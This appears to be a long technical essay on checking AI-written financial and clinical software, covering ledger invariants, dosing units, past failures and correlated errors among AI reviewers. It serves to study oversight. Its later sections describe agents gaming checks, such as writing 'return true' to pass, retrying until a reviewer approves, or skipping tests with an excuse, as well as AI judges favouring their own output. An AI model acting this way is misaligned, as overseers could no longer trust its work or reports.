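A customer pays 12,000 on 1 December for a year's service. An agent writes code that debits the bank account by 12,000 and credits revenue by 12,000. Both amounts are numbers, every required field has a value, and debits equal credits, so the entry passes the type, field and balance checks. It also matches the bank statement, because the money arrived.

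By 31 December, however, the company has earned only 1,000, for one month of service, and still owes the customer eleven more months. The software should have credited the 12,000 to deferred revenue, a liability for services that customers have paid for but not yet received. It should then move 1,000 to revenue each month.

| At 31 December | Agent's version | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 12,000 | 12,000 |
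| Revenue | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Deferred revenue | 0 | 11,000 |

The agent's version overstates revenue by 11,000 and leaves out a liability of the same size. If 500 customers signed up that December, the error would be 5.5 million, and the company might pay bonuses or borrow money based on the inflated revenue. The error also disappears without correction by the end of the following November, when the company has earned the full 12,000, so a check on the finished contract would pass even though the accounts for both years were wrong.

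One more check at the end of each month would catch the mistake:

revenue to date = price × months of service provided ÷ months in the contract

On 31 December this gives 12,000 × 1 ÷ 12 = 1,000. The ledger shows 12,000, so the check fails. The check can run only if the software stores the service dates as well as the payment date.

An engineer could write this check quickly, but an accountant who knows the company's contracts has to supply the rule. Suppose 3,000 of the price pays for installation, which the company finishes in December. If the accountant treats installation as a separate service, December's revenue is 3,000 + 9,000 ÷ 12 = 3,750, and the formula above would reject the correct entry. If the agent that misread the rule also writes the test, the test will probably check for 12,000, and the incorrect code will pass.

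Hoffman's *I had Claude build a real fintech library in two weeks* describes Ledgerly, a library that handles this case properly. Ledgerly turns Stripe payment records into double-entry postings. It puts a year's prepayment into deferred revenue and recognises it over twelve months. Claude wrote all the code and, on most days, chose what to build next. Hoffman made the main decisions and approved or rejected the accounting choices.

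The Ledgerly library has 589 tests, at least one for every case it covers, and its entries balance. Hoffman still isn't sure that every entry is correct. In a comment, he says the entries that scared him "looked clean and were quietly wrong", and he has asked people who keep books for a living to look for mistakes. He is right to ask, because the tests show that the library follows the rules he and Claude settled on, but he is not an accountant and cannot confirm that those rules are correct.

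He also describes a case that counts in the agent's favour. When Stripe pays money into a bank account in another currency, it converts the money and charges a fee. Claude reported that it could not work out the right entries without real examples, and it left the library rejecting such payouts with a clear error message. A bank should prefer this, because staff will notice a rejected payout much sooner than a slightly wrong fee. But a bank could not count on an agent to recognise every case it does not understand.

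### Rules that hold for every entry

Some accounting rules apply to every entry, whatever the contract says. Programs can check these invariants with little computation, and a proof can guarantee that they hold for every input. Each invariant catches a particular kind of error.

The rule that debits must equal credits catches one-sided mistakes, but it misses the December error and any wrong amount that appears on both sides. An agent can also satisfy the rule without fixing the mistake. If an entry is out by $40, the agent might post the $40 to an account for rounding differences, which balances the entry but makes the original mistake harder to find. A sensible check would limit rounding differences to a few cents per entry.

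Another invariant is that the same payment never posts twice. Suppose a shop's software sends a $500 payment to the ledger and the connection fails before the ledger's reply arrives. The software has no confirmation that the payment posted, so it sends the payment again. If the ledger posts both messages, each entry balances, but the customer has paid twice. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the ledger reject any payment whose reference it has already recorded.

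That protection fails if the shop's software creates a new reference for the second attempt. If an agent instead builds the reference from the customer, the amount and the date, the ledger will reject a customer's second genuine $500 payment on the same day. Checking for duplicates also doesn't catch a payment that never posts, which staff can find only by comparing the ledger with the bank's records.

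The last invariant is that the parts of a sum add up to the whole. Dividing $100 over twelve months gives $8.33 a month after rounding, and twelve payments of $8.33 come to $99.96. Over a million such contracts, the software would lose $40,000. It can avoid this by charging $8.34 in four months, and an automated check can easily confirm that the payments total $100. But the check would also pass if the software spread the money over ten months at $10 each, because the check compares only the totals.

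A ledger should have all of these checks. The December entry would still pass every one of them.

### A weight in pounds and a choice of weights

The drug discussed earlier has a dose of 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. A 20 kg child weighs about 44 pounds. If the software receives the number 44 and treats it as kilograms, it calculates 44 × 15 = 660 mg instead of 300 mg, more than twice the right dose. An ordinary type check passes because 44 is a number, and the maximum does not catch the error because 660 mg is below it.

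Unit types can prevent this. The programmer defines pounds and kilograms as different types, instead of storing weights as plain numbers, and lets the dosing function accept only kilograms. If an agent writes code that passes it a weight in pounds, the code will not compile. The agent has to convert the weight first, which gives 19.96 kg and a dose of about 299 mg. Once the types are in place, this check takes little effort and needs no judgement, so there is little reason to build dosing software without it.

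However, the number has to be labelled with the right unit. If a nurse weighs a six-year-old on a scale set to pounds, reads 44 and types it into a box marked "kg", the software receives 44 kilograms, which has consistent units but is the wrong weight. A check against the child's age or last recorded weight could help, since 44 kg is about twice the usual weight of a six-year-old. Someone with clinical experience must set the limits for these checks. If the limits are too tight, nurses will see so many warnings about healthy children that they start to dismiss the warnings.

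Other errors involve no wrong number at all. Doctors often use the Cockcroft-Gault formula to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. They then use the result to set the dose of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. For a man, the formula is:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For example, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL weighs 120 kg, but his ideal weight, which doctors estimate from height and sex, is 70 kg. The formula gives 80 × 120 ÷ 72 = 133 mL/min with his actual weight and 80 × 70 ÷ 72 = 78 mL/min with his ideal weight.

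Creatinine comes mostly from muscle, so using a very heavy patient's full weight tends to overestimate clearance, while using the ideal weight can underestimate it. Some hospitals use an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight plus 40% of the difference between the two. This man's adjusted weight is 90 kg, which gives an estimated clearance of 100 mL/min.

Suppose the hospital's protocol is to halve a drug's dose when clearance is below 90 mL/min. The man gets a full dose if the software uses his actual or adjusted weight, and half a dose if it uses his ideal weight. All three versions have the right units, apply the formula correctly and give a believable result, so they would pass a unit check, a range check and a review by someone who knows only programming.

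A clinician has to decide which weight to use, and the right choice may depend on the drug. Once the hospital has decided, automated tests can enforce the decision. A pharmacist could add this patient as a test case with an expected clearance of 100 mL/min, and any later version of the software that used a different weight would fail. If the specification is only "use the Cockcroft-Gault formula", the agent has to choose the weight itself and may not report its choice.

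### Generated code that outscored human code

Companies can badly misjudge AI-written code if they rely on how few faults their checking tools report, as a study of car software shows. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested an AI coding assistant with AUMOVIO, which supplies software for production vehicles. They compared generated code with AUMOVIO's own code for 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++.

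The researchers wrote checkers that search code for particular patterns. Some rules covered safe coding, such as confirming that data exists before using it, and others covered architecture, such as keeping a system's layers separate. The table shows the average number of violations per function.

| Code | Coding rules, C | Architecture rules, C | Coding rules, C++ | Architecture rules, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
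| Human, already in production | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| AI, five configurations | 1.22–1.80 | 0.54–1.84 | 1.25–2.88 | 0.02–0.24 |

In C, every AI configuration scored better than the engineers whose code was already in use. Zinovyeva and colleagues looked at the code and concluded that the AI versions were probably not safer. The models added protective checks almost everywhere, which raised their scores. Engineers often left out a check because another part of the program had already made sure the data was there, but a tool that searches for patterns within one function counted this as a violation. The extra checks also take up memory and can affect timing, both of which matter in a car.

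Human code had the fewest coding violations in C++, where the rules gave more weight to the company's own conventions. The choice of rules therefore strongly influenced which code looked better.

The researchers did not compile the code, run unit tests or check that it met its requirements, so they did not measure whether it worked. One sample requirement in the paper limits engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. If a model had written 8,000 instead of 6,000, the pattern checkers would probably have given the function the same score. A hospital that chose dosing software because its code had few warnings could miss the same kind of error.

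Despite the high scores, only one of the nine AUMOVIO developers who used the assistant for two weeks said that its code always conformed to the rules. The researchers warn of "false confidence" in code that passes pattern checks but does the wrong thing. They still consider such checkers useful as a quick filter before a change goes in, which is fair as long as nobody treats the score as evidence of safety.

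### Failures before AI wrote code

People wrote and approved the software in two of the best-known failures in medicine and finance. One was the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing at least three of them. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and each needed different equipment in the beam. If an operator chose the wrong treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, the screen showed the correction, but the machine could stay partly set up for the wrong treatment.

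Operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine triggered its software fault only after they had become quick at the keyboard, so a test that entered the data slowly would have passed every time. An earlier model had a similar flaw, but separate hardware prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous state. The makers of the Therac-25 had removed much of that hardware and relied on the software. AI agents can now run far more timing tests than the original developers could, but a physical safeguard works even when nobody has thought of the right test.

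Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after it installed new software incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) presents the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
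2. In 2005 engineers moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a stock exchange programme. It reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so engineers meant to delete the old code at the same time.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked.
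5. When trading began, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when to stop.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, so the new code could have passed all its tests. The fault came from the combination of new code, old code and an incomplete installation.

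The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the loss. This supports having a separate check, though not necessarily a human one, because a program could have compared the software on the eight servers in seconds. An automatic cutoff would also have helped. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it.

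People had several chances to prevent or reduce the loss. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff did not generally read them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which started Power Peg on those too. When compliance staff had earlier reviewed the firm's controls, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned.

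Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that particular mistake but did not review more broadly how its systems might send faulty orders. Chen and Cheng's rule that every escaped defect must lead to a check for its whole class would have required that broader review.

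### Two incidents in 2026

More recent failures have involved AI, but its role is easy to exaggerate. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious failures within a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) sets out the competing accounts. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before managers met to discuss them.

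Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to the engineer's error and to systems that let the error spread further than it should have.

Amazon has a commercial interest in protecting the reputation of AI tools, but it also knows the most about what caused the outages, and the newspaper's report did not identify any faulty AI-written code. The outages are therefore weak evidence against letting agents write software, and better evidence that outdated documents can mislead people as well as agents. Neither account states whether a second person approved the engineer's change.

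Roytburg, citing CNBC, writes that a senior vice president at Amazon told staff that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

AI had a clearer role in a failure at Moonwell in February 2026, and people had approved the change. Moonwell is a blockchain lending service where borrowers pledge digital tokens as security. If the tokens' reported value falls too low, anyone may repay part of the loan and take tokens in return at the reported price.

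One of these tokens, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. To get its price in dollars, the software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, giving about $2,200. According to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a misconfiguration left out the multiplication, so the software priced the token at $1.12.

Automated traders could now repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. They took 1,096 tokens, leaving Moonwell with $1.78 million in loans that the borrowers' collateral no longer covered. The borrowers themselves, roughly 181 people, had net losses totaling about $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026).

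The change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, reports that before release, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, examined all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed human review, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders were in favour. Claude's contributions included a test that the price was above zero, which a price of $1.12 passes.

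Rekt blames the AI for the error, but the contributions it attributes to Claude are mostly checks and tidying, and do not include choosing the faulty price. The public record therefore shows that AI helped write the change and did not flag the mistake, but not that AI made it. The human reviewers and voters also missed it, although anyone who looked at the resulting price would have seen that it was absurd.

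The software treated an amount in ether as an amount in dollars. A simple automated check would have stopped this error, either by requiring every price to carry its unit or by comparing the price with the market price before release. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy, who argued that automated tests normally catch such errors whether a human or an AI writes the code, and that Moonwell had no test to check that the price was sensible.

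The team should have had such a check by then. In November 2025, Moonwell's software had valued one unit of another token at 1,649,934 ether, which led to $3.7 million in bad debt. That loss showed what kind of check was missing, but Moonwell, like Knight after its own earlier loss, did not apply the lesson widely enough.

Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price and restricted new borrowing within four minutes. But traders kept seizing tokens from existing borrowers, because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

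### Errors and the checks that catch them

An automated check could catch nearly all of these errors. An engineer can write some of the checks from general knowledge, but for others someone must first supply a fact about the contract, the patient or the market that the code does not contain.

| Kind of error | Example | Check that can catch it | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced entry | A debit with no matching credit | Equal totals | Nothing beyond the standard rule |
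| Repeated posting | A payment sent again after a lost reply | Unique payment references | What counts as the same payment |
| Lost cents | $100 becomes $99.96 over twelve months | Parts add up to the whole | Which months take the extra cents |
| Wrong accounting rule | A year's fee counted as December revenue | Monthly revenue schedule | When the company earns the money |
| Mixed units | Pounds used as kilograms, or ether as dollars | Unit types | Correct labels on incoming data |
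| Wrong input in the right unit | 44 typed into a box marked "kg" | Comparison with age and earlier weights | Limits that suit real patients |
| Unsettled clinical choice | Actual or ideal weight in the kidney formula | Expected values for chosen patients | A clinical ruling for each drug |
| Fault that depends on timing | A quick correction on the Therac-25 | Tests at varied speeds, and a physical safeguard | Which states are dangerous |
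| Incomplete installation | Knight's eighth server | Comparison of all servers, and automatic trading limits | How much loss to allow before stopping |
| Outdated information | The wiki behind one Amazon outage | Expiry dates and version checks | Whether the content is still true |
| Correct form, wrong behaviour | Car software that allows 8,000 revolutions per minute instead of 6,000 | Tests derived from the requirement | The right limit |

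## Whether AI checkers miss the same errors as AI authors

Most of the checks in the table above work only if someone thinks to write them. A second AI model could look for errors that nobody has listed, at a cost of a few cents per change. Some engineers therefore propose using such a model, perhaps from a different company, as the independent verifier. A bank could run the model from a department that the developers do not control, which would give it managerial and financial independence as well as some technical independence.

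This would still achieve little if the second model missed the same defects as the first.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of defects. Out of 1,000 defects, the first misses 100. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 10 defects (1%) get past both.

If the two tend to miss the same defects, more get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation:

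share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. With both miss rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that pass both checkers, out of 1,000 | Defects the second checker adds to the catch |
|---|---|---|
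| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A team can improve the result by choosing a second checker that is more accurate or less similar to the first, but these two aims can conflict. If the second checker misses 20% of defects but its misses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first checker's, both checkers miss 56 defects, which is no better than the 55 missed with the more accurate but more similar checker.

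### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of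 a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Programs from different universities also failed together, so using programmers from separate institutions did not make the errors independent.

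Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of describing it inaccurately. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

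On a million inputs, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. One very poor version accounts for most of the expected number. The versions written in Pascal shared 419 failures, compared with about three expected by chance.

Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. Each version had to determine whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, and in 87 pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. A ledger could have a similar fault if several models treated every month as 30 days, which gives nearly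 the right interest most of the time.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for a single version to 131 for a group of three. A second check is therefore worth having even when it is not independent, but a bank cannot calculate its risk by multiplying the two miss rates.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more alike as models improved. Better models will miss fewer defects, but another model may be less likely to catch the ones they miss.

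Adding more models gives diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set.

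These results come from questions with short answers, but code shows the same pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Taking a majority vote among five solutions raised reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and that share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

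The overlap was greater on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is a concern for financial and clinical software, where many serious errors occur at a limit, such as the weight at which a maximum dose begins to apply or the last day of a tax year. Most of the twelve models in the study are well behind the current best. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, but several solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

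### Different vendors, fresh sessions and hidden code

The most obvious remedy is to buy the AI reviewer from a different company, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements. By one method of reading the models' internal judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a bank should test the pair it plans to use rather than assume that models from different companies will make different errors.

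*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit from using a different model as a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new session, together found 64 of the errors (43%). One such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

The advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability as much as from its different origin. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and a cheap model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The mixed pair's misses were also somewhat correlated. Its two reviews found 56 and 64 errors separately, so independent reviewers would have found about 96 together, more than the pair did. A model may also spot errors it planted more easily than its own mistakes, because it had the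 right answer when it planted them.

Giving the same model a new session made little difference in Song's experiment. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false reports avoided, compared with 27.1% in the original session. The difference was not statistically significant, and both kinds of review found largely the same errors. Some of Song's records cannot be checked against the models' original output, so the result needs repeating. Still, it gives little support to the safeguard in Abenhaïm's project, where a new session of the same agent checked the code.

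Song also tried hiding the original requirements from the reviewers, so that they had to judge the work by itself. Scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 percentage points, too little to show a reliable benefit. For clinical software, hiding the requirements would probably do harm, because a reviewer can't notice a wrong maximum dose without knowing the right one.

Tests catch many more faults when the model writing them can't see the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models and left out the faults that were easiest to detect. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the faulty code caught about 14% of the remaining faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone.

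Models that see both the code and the description seem to make little use of the description. They did barely better than models that saw only the code, and asking them to reason step by step did not help. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models often wrote tests confirming the faulty behaviour they saw. Only about 3% of the tests written from faulty code exposed the fault.

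Every team that uses AI to write tests should therefore keep the code from the tester, because this takes almost no effort. It isn't enough by itself, since the tests still missed three-quarters of these faults even though they ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the expected answers are right.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most useful recent test, because it used real mistakes by agents. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (proposed fixes) to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls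 how much work a model does before it answers.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.02 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Reviewers usually rejected few correct patches, although Haiku at medium effort rejected 20% of them. Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%. That improvement is well worth twelve cents, but it is not enough for a hospital to install the software.

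The true miss rate is probably lower than 45%, because another model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test required something that the original request did not. The reviewers did best on the few patches that clearly broke a stated requirement, which strengthens the case for AI review when the specification is complete. But they often missed requirements that nobody had written down, and this kind of miss can let a wrong accounting rule into a ledger.

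Asking a model to review the same patch again is unlikely to help. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict. Shen and colleagues also tested two more wrong patches outside the main sample, and all three models accepted both at every effort level. The researchers develop a tool that uses AI review, so they had no reason to make the reviewers look bad.

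An AI reviewer that is allowed to rewrite code can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and revise each other's answers without running them. Claude's revisions raised the share of Codex's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%. Codex's revisions lowered the share of Claude's programs that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three programs but breaking thirteen. An AI reviewer of a ledger should report problems rather than rewrite the code, or the revised code should go through every check again.

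Models do better when someone tells them what kind of error to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs that they had written and that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. When asked to look for security flaws, they identified 70 of the programs as vulnerable. A model can therefore sometimes detect its own errors. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program without distinguishing between secure and insecure code would have scored 100%.

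AI review can also find problems that other checks miss. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, describes a review gate that blocked an AI-written file from OpenCode, a coding agent. The file controls which commands need permission. It had passed all of the project's automated checks and the developer's own review, but the gate produced two findings, both in the second-highest of three severity grades.

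This example has several weaknesses. Kwon relied on the project's record of passing checks instead of rerunning them, and the AI reviewers in the paper graded problems more severely than a later blind assessment did. Kwon's detailed review procedure also did not outperform a one-sentence prompt in a larger test of 184 runs, where the strength of the model mattered more. The example does show that a reviewer can still object to work that has passed every check.

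### Satisfying the check instead of the task

The errors discussed so far are unintentional. An agent may also learn to pass a check without doing the task, as StrongDM's agents did when they wrote "return true". A reviewer that catches most unintentional errors may still be easy to fool this way, so its score on planted defects is weak evidence of how well it detects gaming.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an AI reviewer will approve faulty code. If a pipeline sends code back to the AI author until the reviewer approves it, the approved version may still contain the fault. Suppose a reviewer has a 45% chance of accepting any wrong version. An author that submits three different wrong versions would then get at least one accepted about 83% of the time (1 − 0.55³). The figure would be lower if the reviewer detected the same fault each time. A bank should therefore limit the number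 of attempts and pass the change to a person after a few rejections.

AI checkers may also accept one another's conclusions too readily. Song describes an earlier pilot in which work passed from an AI worker to an AI verifier and then to an AI director. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. A single pilot is weak evidence, but the danger is plausible.

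Shared errors would be serious in a pipeline whose author, tester and reviewer are all models. Suppose the author skips a difficult test and says it is unnecessary. If the tester and reviewer read that explanation, they may accept it and miss the same errors as the author. A bank can reduce this risk by hiding each model's conclusions from the others until all of them have reported.

AI reviewers may also favour the wrong work. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that AI judges prefer their own output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If a pharmacist corrects an agent's dosing code, an AI reviewer might therefore prefer the agent's original. The reviewer should not be told who wrote each version, and it should not be able to overrule the pharmacist's correction.

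### People share blind spots too

Human checkers are not independent either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with human programmers, the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Accountants who trained from the same textbooks may also misread a new rule in the same way. Human reviewers miss many defects too, so AI reviewers should be compared with real human reviewers, not ideal ones.

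However, the human verifier in a pipeline would be checking a model's work rather than another person's, so it matters whether people miss the same defects as models. There is very little evidence on this. In Kwon's study, a quality engineer who was not an expert programmer read five files and noted eight problems. The structured AI review fully identified two of them, partly identified three and missed three, including a document that broke off in the middle. The AI also reported dozens of problems that the engineer had not listed. This suggests that people and models notice different things, but five files are too few to show how much they differ.

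The formula shows why the difference could matter more than accuracy. If an AI reviewer misses 10% of defects and an accountant misses 50%, with no correlation between their misses, together they miss 5%. Two AI reviewers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, together miss 5.5%. On general programming errors, a second AI reviewer is therefore about as good as the accountant and costs far less.

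A second AI model may not help when a rule is missing from the specification. For example, if neither model has the information that the company treats installation as a separate service, both will miss the resulting error every time, but an accountant who knows the contracts may catch it. A bank can test this by giving two models and an accountant the same set of its past errors, then counting how many errors both members of each pair miss.

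## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A supplier might answer doubts about its checkers by pointing to the software's record, for example that it has handled every payment for six months without a reported mistake. This evidence is attractive because it counts equally no matter who wrote the code or whether anyone has read it. One can also estimate how much a clean record proves.

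### Three divided by the number of uses

Suppose software fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and that the uses are independent of each other and representative of future ones. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

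The second line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. So 300 uses without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100, and 3 million support a claim of at most one in a million. If one use fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

A ledger that posts 10 million entries a day reaches 3 million in just over seven hours. A dose calculator that a hospital uses 2,000 times a day takes 1,500 days to get there, or about four years.

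An error rate of one in a million would mean ten wrong postings a day in the ledger and one wrong dose every 500 days at the hospital. To show that they average at most one failure a year, the bank and the hospital would each need about three years without a failure. The ledger's high volume is an advantage only when the bank can tolerate a fixed share of wrong postings, which is reasonable if the errors are small and staff can correct them.

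The same reasoning applies to code changes. Vercel's upper bound for the revert rate of unreviewed low-risk changes is 0.6%. At that rate, a team that merged 900 changes a month would revert about five of them. That may be acceptable for a website, but in ledger software, each of the five could be a serious error.

### Why the bound is usually too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software. A team that changes its dose calculator every week will never collect four years of evidence about any one version. This weakens the case for releasing unread code, because the method is attractive for the rapid changes it allows, and each change means that the team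 must start collecting evidence again.

If structural gates show that a change left the dosing function and everything it depends on untouched, the hospital can argue that the function's record still counts. The hospital would still need to check that the new code passes the function the right weight.

Restarting the count after a fix can be too lenient. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a more cautious rule, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix made no difference. Under one simple set of starting assumptions, a hospital that wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed needs 4,602 uses without a failure. If one use fails, it needs 9,229 in total.

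Test inputs also have to resemble real ones. If one in every 1,000 patients is a newborn, a record of 3 million doses without a failure includes only 3,000 doses for newborns. The bound on the failure rate is then one in 1,000 for newborns, compared with one in a million for all patients. A hospital should calculate the bound separately for each group of patients whose doses follow different rules.

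Failures also tend to cluster. Ten million postings on an ordinary Tuesday in March are good evidence about ordinary Tuesdays, but they include no year-end entries. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites research in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when the other evidence is weak, more clean runs can even make a cautious assessor less confident. A long clean run might mean that the software is reliable, or that its failures come in bursts and the run fell between two of them.

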